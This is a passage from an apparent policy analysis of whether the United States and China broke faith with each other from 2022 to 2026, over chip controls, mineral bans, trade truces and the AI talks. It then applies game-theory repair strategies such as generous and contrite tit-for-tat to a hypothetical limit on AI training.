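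The countermeasures did not persuade Russia to end its suspension. In *Russian minister rips Washington nuclear arms treaty 'ultimatums'*, the deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov demands that Washington "abandon its fundamentally hostile stance" and blames it for wrecking arms control. Outside criticism did not change Moscow's position either. The European Union deplored the suspension in *Arms Control* (2023), a statement by its diplomatic service, the EEAS, and NATO's members jointly sided with Washington. TASS reported that the Russian ministry took NATO's statement as proof that future arms talks should count British and French weapons too. Because these critics were Washington's allies, their support is weak evidence of what neutral governments believed. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with the suspension still in place, and the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement of the Ministry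 of Foreign Affairs of Russia Concerning the Expiration* (2026) still blamed the suspension partly on how poorly the treaty was being implemented.

### Signs of a pretext

To judge whether China left the training ceiling for an honest reason, an observer can first look at what it did before leaving. An honest government would normally raise the suspected violation through the agreed channel and name the act, the date and the clause. But it may have to withhold some of these details to protect its sources. Washington spent years accusing Russia of violating the INF Treaty before it publicly named the missile. An opportunist can also file complaints for years to build a record.

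A withdrawal that goes no further than the breach is also a better sign of good faith than a broad one, but even a narrow withdrawal can remove the part that matters most. Russia said that it would keep New START's numerical limits, but it ended the inspections and data exchanges that were Washington's best means of checking. In the U.S. State Department's *2024 New START Treaty Implementation Report* (2025), Washington could not certify Russian compliance. It concluded that Russia had not gone far above the limits in 2024, though it might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number. The Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces Under New START* quotes this conclusion.

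The terms each state sets for a return to the agreement may be more revealing. Washington asked Russia to admit inspectors and attend the commission, which Russia could have done within weeks. Moscow wanted "political will" and good-faith efforts toward a general de-escalation, according to Interfax's *Decision to suspend New START could be reversible*. Nobody could have said for certain when Washington had met those terms. Vague demands don't prove a pretext, though, and a state acting in bad faith can also make precise demands that the other could never accept.

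Suppose that honest states offer precise and achievable terms 80 percent of the time after leaving an agreement, and opportunists do so 40 percent of the time. If China has proved the American breach and offers such terms, an observer's belief in its honesty should rise from one half to two thirds. But these terms are easy to write. Once opportunists learn that observers look for such terms, they will offer them as often as honest states do, and the observer's belief will return to one half.

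Returning to the agreement is harder to fake. If the United States gives up the forbidden model and opens its laboratories, and China still stays out, there is a strong case that China's withdrawal was a pretext. But few accused states ever offer a full remedy, so observers can rarely apply this test. Even if China withdrew sincerely, it might reject a fair offer because it came from Washington, as the experiments on peace proposals would suggest.

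Finally, an observer can look at how soon after the exit China starts a training run. Starting one right away would suggest advance planning, as the American missile test did after the INF Treaty ended. But the treaty had allowed research on such missiles, and a government that thinks its rival is cheating has good reason to prepare before it leaves. To tell this kind of preparation from bad faith, the observer would need to know whether it began before or after the government first saw evidence of the breach, and the documents that could show this usually stay secret for decades.

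## The American and Chinese accounts of who broke faith, 2022 to 2026

Since 2022, Washington and Beijing have several times accused each other of breaking their word. Most documents that could show what either government intended are still secret, but the public record shows when each disputed act took place and usually which promise the other side said it broke.

### The October 2022 chip controls

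On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring companies to get a license to sell China the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making advanced chips. It said China was using such chips in weapons, military planning and human rights abuses. The Chinese Foreign Ministry replied the next day that Washington was abusing export controls to hold back Chinese companies and keep its technological supremacy.

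Beijing could not point to any agreement with Washington about chips. In December 2022 it complained to the World Trade Organization, whose rules restrict export bans, and Washington answered that the organization was the wrong place to judge national security. For years Washington had been content to stay a couple of chip generations ahead, but in September 2022 Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, said the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible". China may have taken the old practice for an understanding, but there is little sign that Washington did. The controls therefore look like a hostile act rather than a defection. Washington described them as protection against what China might do with the chips, not as a response to a broken promise.

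China responded mostly by restricting mineral exports. In August 2023 it began requiring licenses to export gallium and germanium, two metals used in semiconductors. Washington tightened its chip controls again on 2 December 2024, and a day later China banned exports of both metals and of antimony to the United States. The Business Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) describes the ban as retaliation and reports that China accounts for 99 percent of the world's primary low-purity gallium.

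The one-day gap supports that description. Beijing cited national security, as Washington had, but its separate ban on sales to the American military would have been enough for that purpose, so punishment better explains the wider ban.

### The AI talks of 2024

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in San Francisco in November 2023 to begin government talks on AI, and Fudan University in Shanghai traces the present dialogue to that meeting. Officials met once, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Washington said afterwards that it had raised the misuse of AI, including by China, while Beijing said it had protested against American restrictions on its AI industry.

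The two governments disagreed about the scope of the talks. American officials treated AI safety and chip controls as separate subjects, while the Chinese side treated the controls as part of American conduct on AI. In the Chinese view, a new chip control therefore violated the spirit of safety talks, even though American officials considered it irrelevant to them. This meant the two governments could clash over a safety agreement even while both complied with its terms. They held no second round of talks under Biden.

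Six months later, on 16 November 2024, the two presidents met in Lima, and the White House reported that both had affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. China had suspended arms-control consultations with the United States that July to protest American arms sales to Taiwan, so even a one-sentence agreement on nuclear weapons was an achievement.

The promise was also easy to make, because neither government was known to want a machine to launch its missiles, and neither offered the other any means of checking. A hostile government would have had little reason to refuse, so the agreement should barely have reduced either side's mistrust. Still, the presidents settled a narrow point on which their interests matched, 16 days before the next round of chip controls.

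### The Geneva truce of May 2025

By April 2025 a trade war had raised American tariffs on most Chinese goods to 145 percent and Chinese tariffs on American goods to 125 percent. On 4 April China also began requiring export licenses for seven rare earth elements. After talks in Geneva, the two governments agreed in a joint statement on 12 May to cut the tariffs to 30 and 10 percent for 90 days. China also promised to suspend or remove the non-tariff countermeasures it had taken against the United States since 2 April.

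Within three weeks each accused the other of breaking the deal:

| Act in 2025 | The other side's account |
|---|---|
| 13 May: Washington warns that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips may break American export rules | Beijing: the guidance undermines the Geneva consensus |
| Later in May: rare earth licenses arrive slowly | Washington: China is not lifting its countermeasures as promised |
| Late May: Washington restricts sales of chip-design software and jet-engine parts, and says it will revoke Chinese students' visas | Beijing: the United States has seriously undermined the consensus |

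Trump wrote on 30 May that China "HAS TOTALLY VIOLATED ITS AGREEMENT WITH US". The Chinese Commerce Ministry denied it on 2 June and listed the Huawei guidance, the software restrictions and the visas as American violations.

If the story starts with the rare earths, China broke the deal and Washington punished it, but if it starts on 13 May, a day after the joint statement, Washington acted first. The statement contained no promise about chip controls, though, so Beijing had to argue that Washington had violated its spirit. The date of the guidance also has an innocent explanation. Companies were due to start complying on 15 May with a Biden-era rule on AI chip exports, and the Commerce Department issued the guidance when it announced that it was dropping that rule. The department first said that using the chips anywhere in the world broke American rules, then soon softened this to a warning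 about risk. That looks more like haste than a plan to wreck the truce, though Chinese officials had no way to be sure.

The text Washington relied on was ambiguous. China's license requirement applied to exports to every country, so Beijing could argue that it was not a measure "against the United States." Chinese rules also allow officials up to 45 working days to decide on a license, and Trump made his accusation 18 days after the statement. Some of the delay could have been ordinary paperwork, but some was probably deliberate, because Beijing had found that American carmakers and arms manufacturers could not do without the magnets.

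The American restrictions of late May look like punishment, or at least pressure. Trump and Xi spoke on 5 June, and their negotiators met in London on 9 and 10 June. China agreed to approve rare earth licenses, and Washington agreed to lift a set of restrictions. By early July Washington had told the software companies that they could sell to China again. A promise of licenses would have been a poor reason to give way so soon if Washington had restricted the software to protect itself or because it had lost faith in Beijing. Washington kept the warning about Huawei chips, as it would if it saw that measure as protection.

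### The affiliates rule and the rare earth controls

In August 2025 the two governments extended the truce to 10 November. On 29 September the Commerce Department announced that any company at least half owned by firms on its export blacklist would face the same restrictions as its owners. The department said this closed a loophole that had let listed firms buy through subsidiaries. Beijing saw the rule as extending the blacklist to thousands of companies, two weeks after trade talks in Madrid that both sides had described as constructive.

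China replied on 9 October by adding five more rare earths to its list. From 1 December, it would also have required a license for many goods made abroad with as little as 0.1 percent of controlled Chinese material by value. License applications connected with the most advanced chips, or with AI with potential military uses, would have needed case-by-case approval. The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* reports that the package also covered industrial diamonds and lithium battery technology.

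The next day Trump threatened an additional 100 percent tariff. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, later called the controls an attempt to seize power over the world's supply chains. The Chinese Commerce Ministry said on 12 October that Washington had introduced a string of restrictions since Madrid and damaged the atmosphere for talks. In the American account the dispute began on 9 October, and in the Chinese account it began on 29 September.

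China had probably prepared the controls earlier, since ten days is a short time to draft rules this elaborate. Early preparation doesn't make the affiliates rule a pretext, because China had good reason to keep a reply ready after the quarrel of May and June. The breadth of the controls is harder to justify as punishment, because they reached manufacturers in every country, most of which had nothing to do with the American rule. If the aim was to teach American officials that blacklisting subsidiaries would hurt the United States, a narrower measure would have been enough.

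Trump and Xi settled the matter in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025. China suspended the October controls and Washington suspended the affiliates rule, each for a year. The terms were precise and either side could check them within days, so neither government had to trust the other more than before. That again suggests the measures were punishment or bargaining, because a government acting on a revised belief about the other's intentions would have wanted evidence that those intentions had improved.

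The two accounts of the bargain never quite matched, however. Washington said Beijing had promised to all but end its mineral controls, while Beijing had announced only suspensions, and licensing continued. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, an American research organization, says in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) that licensing still applies under the later extension of the suspension, and that the separate ban on exports to American military users also remains in force.

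### Copied models and the summits of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic said that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used thousands of false accounts to train their own models on answers from Anthropic's model, Claude. The White House took up the complaint in April, accusing Chinese entities of copying American models on an industrial scale. It said it would look for ways to hold them accountable, a phrase broad enough to include sanctions. Beijing rejected the charge as groundless.

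The two governments had not agreed on any limit on such copying, so even if the charge were true, China would not have defected. Sanctions would be an unfriendly but mostly lawful reply. They would make sense as a way to protect the American lead, which each copied model narrows, but they would do little to build trust. Washington accused Chinese companies, but Beijing took the complaint as an attack on the country's AI industry.

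Trump still visited Beijing in May. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) reports an agreement to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun as saying that the two presidents also agreed to intergovernmental talks on AI.

According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese commentators said that Washington wanted talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, especially after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July. Dulles read Soviet concessions in much the same way, taking friendly steps as signs of weakness. The commentators also expected Washington to tighten its controls further. It did so within four months, which probably made a generous reading of the next friendly step no more likely.

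American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade consultations in September, just before Xi's state visit to Washington. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) had described the planned meeting as the first dialogue on AI under the Trump administration. The meeting came 28 months after the Geneva round.

During the visit, the two presidents agreed to establish a regular AI dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Their governments' accounts of the result differed slightly. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) puts the next exchange "in November 2026". The White House's version, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), puts it "by November 2026". The White House also said the presidents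 had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". China's Foreign Ministry said only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, and its own list used only "AI".

The two governments could not produce matching accounts of a friendly meeting two days after it ended. A disagreement over a preposition or a name is unlikely to end a safety agreement, but a limit on training would involve much more wording that they could dispute.

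The incident channel has a larger gap. Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, asks in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* whether "incident" would cover a stolen model, an intrusion carried out with AI, or a market crash. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. If Washington expected a warning about a stolen model and Beijing thought the agreement did not cover one, Washington would see China's silence as a defection, while Beijing would see it as ordinary discretion.

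Xinhua's list also omits two disputes that mattered later. It includes no American promise to refrain from new chip controls and no commitment on copied models, although Asia Times had reported in July that intellectual property would be near the top of the agenda.

### What happened to the truce in November

The trade truce was due to lapse on 10 November 2026, but China announced on 9 November that it would extend its side until 10 January 2027, and Washington extended several of its own suspensions. *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (Ma, 2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper Global Times, lists the suspension of the affiliates rule among them.

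Both sides complained while extending the Busan truce. The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026) reports that Bessent urged China to carry out its Busan commitments "fully and immediately", and that Greer named farm purchases, rare earths and other critical minerals. A former American official told the newspaper that the administration was tracking China's promises and that some officials thought China had "overpromised and underdelivered". China expressed "serious concern" about American sanctions on two Chinese companies that Washington linked to Cuban oil shipping.

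A week later, on 16 November, the Commerce Department issued its new rule on overseas chips. NDTV Profit's *China Threatens Countermeasures After US Shuts Its 'Rent-A-Chip' Loophole* reports that the rule requires licenses for advanced chips going to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, with some exemptions. Suppliers also need a license if they know that an overseas data center will use the chips to provide significant computing power to companies based in China. Data centers that already do so have 90 days from the rule's effective date to obtain approval.

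Washington's stated purpose was to keep restricted customers from getting around the existing controls. The rule's design fits that protective purpose, since it applies to computing power wherever the chips are. In Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026), Guo called the rule "typical economic coercion" and said it ran counter to the two sides' common understandings. The Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*.

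Guo did not name the understanding he meant, but it could be either of two items on the published list from September. One is the promise of a relationship based on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity", which is too vague to show whether a particular export rule breaks it. The other is the extension of earlier trade outcomes, which Washington had honored by leaving the affiliates rule suspended. Beijing could argue that Washington was using one rule to take back what it had conceded on another, since both reach Chinese companies through their dealings abroad. This is a fair complaint about the spirit of the truce, but it does not show a breach.

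China then held back. On 24 November, eight days after the rule, it extended the suspension of its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony to 27 January 2027. If China had been playing tit-for-tat and had counted the rule as a defection, it would have let the ban return. A year earlier, it had responded to the affiliates rule after ten days with its broadest controls yet.

One explanation is that Beijing did not blame Trump. In NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero says that officials there saw divisions within his administration behind the latest curbs and wanted to preserve the relationship with him. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, has favored selling American chips to China, while Bessent has been more hawkish, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Jensen Huang,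 the chief executive of Nvidia and a leading opponent of strict controls, resigned early in November. Trump helped bring him back on 23 November, within eight days of the administration tightening chip controls.

If Chinese officials thought one faction had written the rule, they could infer less from it about what Trump would do next and had less reason to mistrust him further. They may have been too generous to Trump, who said on 20 November that he wanted only "older chips" sold to China and could accept selling none.

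The day after the minerals extension, the United States announced plans for new tariffs on major trading partners, including 20 percent on Chinese goods. China asked for a return to dialogue and reserved the right to respond.

### Whether the November AI talks took place

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for both countries to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The military AI agreement that Bessent described also came from this meeting. After returning to Washington, Trump announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails", but KJZZ found no details of what these would be or when the two sides would negotiate them.

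Bessent had said before the summit that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The Taiwanese newspaper UDN reported that the next session between officials was set for 27 November, after the leaders had gone home, but it remains unclear whether the officials met that day or what they achieved. If they did not meet, Washington could use its account of September to say that the presidents' conversation counted as an exchange "by November", and Beijing could use its own to say that it was still owed a meeting.

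Even a delay would be weak evidence of bad faith. In September the two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", but it was still unfinished in late November. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) attributes the slow progress to differing views within the American administration. Officers from the two countries kept meeting, in Washington on 2 and 3 November and in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November.

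### Hard bargaining as an alternative explanation

Bargaining between rivals can explain much of this record without any collapse of trust. The United States wants to stay ahead in AI, China wants to catch up, and each controls supplies that the other needs. Two governments in that position would threaten each other, trade concessions and complain about delivery even if each knew exactly what the other wanted. On this reading, accusing the other side of bad faith is another way to seek larger concessions.

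The timing supports this. In 2025 the two governments returned to an agreement about four weeks after the Huawei guidance and again a month after the affiliates rule. Neither government first proved that its intentions had changed. They exchanged licenses for software and one suspension for another. China's latest extensions run for only two months and end close together in January, which gives Beijing something to offer in the next round of talks. Glaser noticed that the minerals suspension now roughly matches the truce.

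Some Chinese scholars clearly see the conflict of interest, and their accounts don't depend on either side misunderstanding the other's motives. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University told NDTV that the Shenzhen summit would not change America's choice to compete with China. Cui Fan, an economist in Beijing quoted in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), thinks that Washington wants to manage AI risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. Bessent himself says something close to this.

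Bargaining explains tariffs and minerals better than it explains chips. Washington has allowed some sales, but it has kept the core of its 2022 controls through every truce and moved to close the gaps in them. China has been slow to buy the H200 chips it can now get under license. Bessent told CNBC that there was a "paucity of orders" as the Chinese tried to build their own chips, according to Reuters. If Beijing were only haggling over access, it would presumably take the chips on offer. Building its own makes more sense if it expects Washington to cut off the supply, so mistrust seems to have changed Beijing's behavior, at least on chips.

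The two readings can also reinforce each other. If one side threatens a mineral ban to get better terms, the other has a reason to find new suppliers, and its search then looks like preparation for a break. Washington has been urging other countries to rely less on Chinese minerals since well before the latest truce, and Beijing could take that as a sign of how long Washington expects the truce to last.

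Whichever reading is right, a trade truce is weak evidence about how the two countries would treat an AI safety agreement. If China stops shipping gallium, American buyers know within weeks and Washington can raise tariffs the same month. The loss is mostly financial, and a new deal can restore the trade. A secret training run might go unnoticed for much longer and give the country that ran it a lead that no later deal could take away. A government that keeps the truce because it would gain little by cheating could therefore still break a training limit.

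Suppose, as an invented example, that 80 of every 100 governments that would keep an AI limit also keep a trade truce, and that 70 of every 100 that would break the limit keep the truce too. An observer who starts with even odds that China or the United States would keep the limit should raise that chance only to 53 percent if the country keeps the truce, and lower it to 40 percent if the country lets the truce collapse. The observer could learn much about AI from the truce only if the two groups of governments behaved very differently in trade.

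Quarrels over soybeans, blacklists and rented chips also do not show that either government would hide an AI accident from the other. Biden and Xi reached their understanding on nuclear weapons while their governments were fighting over chips, and Trump and Xi agreed on the incident channel while their officials were still arguing about what each side had promised in Busan.

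## Forgiveness, contrition and restitution

Neither Washington nor Beijing admitted to breaking its word in any of these disputes. Yet most of the repairs game theorists have proposed require either the injured state to overlook an offense or the offender to accept a penalty without retaliating.

Suppose again that the United States and China are keeping to a limit on AI training. In round 2 an American government laboratory miscounts its computing power and goes over the limit. Neither side makes another mistake. If both play plain tit-for-tat, they take turns retaliating from then on. Several other strategies would end the retaliation.

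### Recovering from a single error

A player using generous tit-for-tat always answers restraint with restraint, but lets some defections pass at random.

In contrite tit-for-tat, both players start in good standing. A player loses good standing by defecting against an opponent who has it, and regains it by cooperating for one round. A player defects on purpose only if it is in good standing and its opponent is not. So an offender accepts one round of punishment without retaliating, and the punishment doesn't count as a new offense.

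A player using Pavlov repeats its last move if that move had a good result and otherwise switches. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs used earlier, 5 and 3 count as good and 1 and 0 as bad.

The table shows the American move first and the Chinese move second. Generous players forgive at random, so their column shows only one possible course, in which China retaliates, the United States retaliates in turn, and China then forgives.

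| Round | Generous tit-for-tat | Contrite tit-for-tat | Pavlov |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (the error) | Defection, restraint | Defection, restraint | Defection, restraint |
| 3 | Restraint, defection | Restraint, defection | Defection, defection |
| 4 | Defection, restraint | Restraint, restraint | Restraint, restraint |
| 5 | Restraint, restraint | Restraint, restraint | Restraint, restraint |

Two Pavlov players recover from an accidental defection only after both have defected. The United States gets 5 from its accidental defection in round 2 and so defects again, while China gets 0 and switches to defection. Each gets 1 in round 3, and both then switch back to restraint. Over the two rounds, the United States collects 6 and China 1, so the offender keeps its accidental gain. Under contrite tit-for-tat, each side gets 5 over the same two rounds.

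Pavlov has worse problems. Against a state that always defects, it switches back to restraint every other round and averages 0.5, when it could get 1 by defecting. It also fails when governments move in turns, as they often do with trade controls. Neill shows that one error then traps two Pavlov players in a repeating cycle of six turns, only two of which are acts of restraint. Generosity and contrition still restore cooperation after such an error.

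### How much forgiveness is safe

If China forgives too often, the United States can gain by cheating. Suppose China forgives a share *q* of defections and, for now, that a payoff next round is worth as much as one today. If the United States cheats once and then returns to restraint, it first gets 5 instead of 3, a gain of 2. In the next round, China retaliates with probability 1 − *q*, and the United States then gets 0 instead of 3. Its expected loss is 3(1 − *q*), which must be at least 2 to deter cheating, so *q* can be at most one third.

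China must also consider a United States that cheats in every round. It would get 5 when China forgives and 1 when China retaliates, for an average of 1 + 4*q*. That stays at or below 3 if *q* is at most one half. The standard formula takes the smaller of the two limits:

*q* = min{1 − (*T* − *R*) / (*R* − *S*), (*R* − *P*) / (*T* − *P*)}

Here *T* is the payoff from defecting alone, *R* from mutual restraint, *P* from mutual defection and *S* from showing restraint alone. With *T* = 5, *R* = 3, *P* = 1 and *S* = 0, the answer is one third.

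Even with this much generosity, one error leads to two retaliations on average. China retaliates for the American error with probability 2/3, the United States retaliates for that with probability 2/3, and so on, so the expected number is 2/3 + 4/9 + 8/27 + ... = 2.

Generosity helps a lot when errors keep happening. In the long run, two plain tit-for-tat players who each misread 5 percent of the other's moves show restraint only half the time. If both forgive a third of the defections they see, that rises to about 92 percent. They also don't need to work out what went wrong, because forgiveness ends a quarrel equally well whether it began with a misperception or an implementation error.

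A state that discounts the future is more tempted to cheat, so China can't safely be as generous toward it. At a discount factor of 0.9, the limit on generosity falls to 26 percent, and an error leads to nearly three retaliations on average. The limit also falls as the prize for cheating grows. If defecting alone pays 6 instead of 5, China can't safely forgive anything, even if both states value the future as much as the present. A government that believes the AI race has one winner will therefore have little room for generosity on the training limit, though it may have plenty on incident reports.

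### Tournaments with errors

Tit-for-tat won Axelrod's computer tournaments, which had no noise, meaning random errors that obscure what a player did or meant to do. Bendor, Kramer and Stout (1991), in *When in Doubt*, ran a tournament with noise, and tit-for-tat did rather poorly. The successful entries were generally generous, cooperating more than their partners did. The philosopher Patrick Grim describes a similar result that Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund published in 1992. In their simulation, higher-scoring strategies spread through a population, and with errors in play the eventual winner was generous tit-for-tat.

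The best repair depends on the opponents. Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, compared all three and found generous tit-for-tat highly effective against players who had not adapted to noise. Contrite tit-for-tat did even better against players who had, because it restored cooperation quickly without the risk of exploitation. Pavlov was "not robust". But the noise in their study consisted of errors in carrying out a choice, which contrition can repair, so their result is little evidence of how contrition would do if states mostly misread each other.

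A player can also wait for more evidence before it responds. *Is it Accidental or Intentional?* (Au and Nau, 2006) describes a program that Au and Nau entered in a 2005 competition with 165 contestants. The payoffs were again 5, 3, 1 and 0, and each move had a 10 percent chance of being reversed. The program learned the other player's habits during the game. When the other player departed from those habits, the program kept using its old model of that player for a few rounds to see whether the change would last. The best version finished third, behind two programs that each led a team of entries designed to give it points.

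Au and Nau accepted that their program would sometimes be slow to respond to a real change of policy, because they had found it hard to rebuild cooperation once both players were defecting. The same judgment seems right for a late incident report. It is more doubtful for a secret training run, since a few rounds of patience could give the cheater a lasting lead.

### Experiments with people

Unlike a computer program, a person might resent a defection. In *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction*, Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar (2002) tested generosity on participants in Amsterdam and analyzed the choices of 184 of them. In each of 53 rounds, a participant held ten coins and decided how many to give to a partner. Each coin was worth twice as much to the partner as to the participant.

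The partner was really a computer program. It opened by giving six coins, then gave either as many as it had last received or one more. In three quarters of the conditions, the experimenters took two coins off an intended gift in eight of the rounds. Only the giver learned of the change.

With the strict partner, participants gave an average of 7.6 coins without noise, but only between 4.6 and 5.5 with it. With the generous partner, they gave 6.8 without noise and between 6.3 and 6.8 with it, so the noise made almost no difference. Participants also thought worse of the strict partner when there was noise, while their opinion of the generous one remained good.

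Averaged over all conditions, however, the generous partner earned 8.0 per round, hardly more than the strict partner's 7.9. Nearly all of the gain from its generosity went to the participants. A government could accept that if it wants both countries to do well, but would not if it minds its rival's gains.

Van Lange and colleagues expect generosity to fail in some settings. In simulations where noise affected at least half of all moves, players did better by giving slightly less than they had received. Generosity also invites exploitation by people who mainly want to beat their partner, and groups tend to be more competitive than individuals. Both warnings seem to apply to two governments in a technology race.

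*Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, 2012) reports a larger experiment in which people played each other. At Harvard, 384 subjects played a series of repeated prisoner's dilemmas, each with a 7 in 8 chance of continuing after every round. In the main treatments, each move had a 1 in 8 chance of being reversed. Subjects learned when their own move was reversed but not when their partner's was.

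They separate leniency, which means not retaliating for a first defection, from forgiveness, which means returning to restraint after having retaliated. Errors made people both more lenient and more forgiving. The following results come from the treatment with the largest benefit from cooperation, where mutual restraint paid 6, defecting alone 8, mutual defection 0 and being restrained alone −2:

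| Chance that a move came out reversed | Restraint in all rounds | Restraint after the partner's first defection | Return to restraint after retaliating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 42% | 19% |
| 1 in 16 | 82% | 77% | 47% |
| 1 in 8 | 59% | 66% | 32% |

In an experiment, the most common cooperative strategy at the highest error rate was tit-for-two-tats, in which a player retaliates only after two defections in a row. Many subjects said afterwards that they had attributed the first defection to error. Fudenberg and colleagues estimate that 20 percent of subjects used tit-for-two-tats and that it earned about 30 points per game. Another 23 percent always defected, which earned about 21 points.

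Leniency was profitable only when the benefit of cooperation was large enough. In the treatment with the smallest benefit, always defecting was the only equilibrium, and it was the most common and most profitable strategy. Tit-for-two-tats is also open to abuse by anyone who recognizes it. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a rival could defect every other round without provoking a response and average 4 instead of the 3 it would get from steady cooperation. The Harvard subjects did not exploit each other this way, but a foreign ministry with years to study its opponent probably would. A government therefore has a reason to forgive somewhat unpredictably, as a generous tit-for-tat player does.

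Nobody in the main treatments seems to have used Pavlov, although the biologists Claus Wedekind and Manfred Milinski reported in 1996 that most of their subjects did. Fudenberg and colleagues think the 1996 data look more like a form of permanent retaliation, because the subjects rarely returned to restraint after both players had defected.

*It's Payback Time* (Bigoni, Casari and colleagues, 2022) reanalyzed the Harvard data using a strategy called Payback, which resembles tit-for-tat but can be part of an equilibrium. Payback accounts for most of the support that Fudenberg and colleagues found for tit-for-tat, so some subjects who seemed to be simply retaliating may have been following a rule that makes more strategic sense.

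Arechar, Dreber and colleagues (2016), in *Communicating Intentions in Noisy Repeated Games*, repeated two of the Harvard treatments with new subjects in Nottingham, keeping the same payoffs and error rate. Cooperation was again higher when it was worth more, but the levels and the difference were smaller. Nottingham subjects cooperated 33 percent of the time in the better treatment and 25 percent in the worse one, compared with 49 and 32 percent at Harvard. (The Harvard figures cover only the last four games of each session, after subjects had gained some experience.)

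Other Nottingham subjects could tell their partner which move they had intended. These messages raised cooperation from 33 to 44 percent in the treatment with the stronger incentive to cooperate, but cooperation fell from 25 to 21 percent in the other. Arechar and colleagues suggest that a claim to have meant well isn't credible when the speaker has little reason to cooperate. *I'm just a soul whose intentions are good* (2017), the published version of the study, reports that most messages were honest, although most participants lied at least occasionally.

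An explanation such as "our laboratory miscounted" is a message of this kind. The results suggest that Beijing would be more likely to believe it, and right to do so, if Washington plainly benefited from the training limit. But the subjects knew the exact chance of an error, and no government knows how often its rival's laboratories miscount. A government will excuse too much if it overestimates that chance and retaliate against accidents if it underestimates it.

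### Why contrition can't repair a misperception

Contrition works only if the offender knows it has offended. Suppose both states play contrite tit-for-tat, and in round 2 the American laboratory stays within the limit but China wrongly sees a breach.

In round 3 China defects, believing that the United States has lost its good standing. The United States shows restraint, because as far as it knows nothing has gone wrong. China takes that restraint as an apology and considers the matter closed. But to the United States, China's defection was unprovoked, so it punishes China in round 4. China has by then returned to restraint, so it sees the punishment as a new offense and punishes the United States in round 5. The two keep taking turns punishing each other. A single misperception therefore leads contrite players into the same pattern as plain tit-for-tat.

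The same thing happens if the American breach was real but Washington won't accept that it was a breach. When Washington accuses China of bad faith for suspending the limit, it implies that China had nothing to punish. By its own account, the United States is then in good standing and owes China no restraint. The moves are the same whether American officials believe this or know it is false.

Sometimes the offender can't know that it has defected. In the 2005 competition, noise could reverse a program's move without the program finding out. Au and Nau point out that the two players then had different records of the same round. An American president could likewise be unaware of an American defection if laboratory staff falsified their logs.

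Sometimes both sides have offended. Van Lange and colleagues cite Wu and Axelrod's example of a South Korean airliner that strayed over the Soviet Union. The Soviets shot it down, killing all 269 people aboard, and Cold War tension rose sharply for a short time. If two contrite players had each defected by accident, both would show restraint in the next round. In practice, each side could more easily be angry about the other's part in the disaster than sorry about its own.

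Contrition can work between enemies when the facts are clear. Au and Nau repeat a British officer's story from the First World War. Soldiers on both sides of the trenches were standing in the open when a German salvo landed near them, hurting nobody. A German climbed up, shouted that his side was sorry and blamed the "damned Prussian artillery". Au and Nau think the British believed him because the German infantry had behaved as though they wanted peace. The British had also seen the shells arrive, and the men who apologized had not fired them, which made the apology much easier to give.

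A government can accept a penalty without admitting anything. Washington could keep denying that it had broken a limit, yet not retaliate when China suspended its own restraint for a round. This would be enough to restore cooperation in these models, because the players respond only to each other's moves. The difficulty would be explaining at home why the president was not answering what he had called a betrayal.

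### Penalties that nobody wants to cancel

Now suppose Washington admits the breach, and this one was deliberate. China still has to decide what penalty to impose. Washington may not believe a threat of mutual defection, since both sides would gain by canceling it when the time came.

Economists call this the problem of renegotiation. Joseph Farrell and Eric Maskin analyzed it in 1989, and Eric van Damme studied it in the repeated prisoner's dilemma the same year. Roughly, an agreement is renegotiation-proof if the players never reach a point where both would rather switch to another part of it. A plan for mutual punishment fails this test because both would rather switch to the part where they cooperate.

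A different penalty passes this test. The offender shows restraint for one round while the victim defects, and then both return to restraint. Two contrite players do this after an implementation error. We can use the discount factor, *d*, to check whether the penalty also works against deliberate cheating.

If the United States cheats and then accepts the penalty, it gets 5 followed by 0, instead of 3 followed by 3. Cheating doesn't pay if

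3 + 3*d* ≥ 5,

so the discount factor must be at least two thirds.

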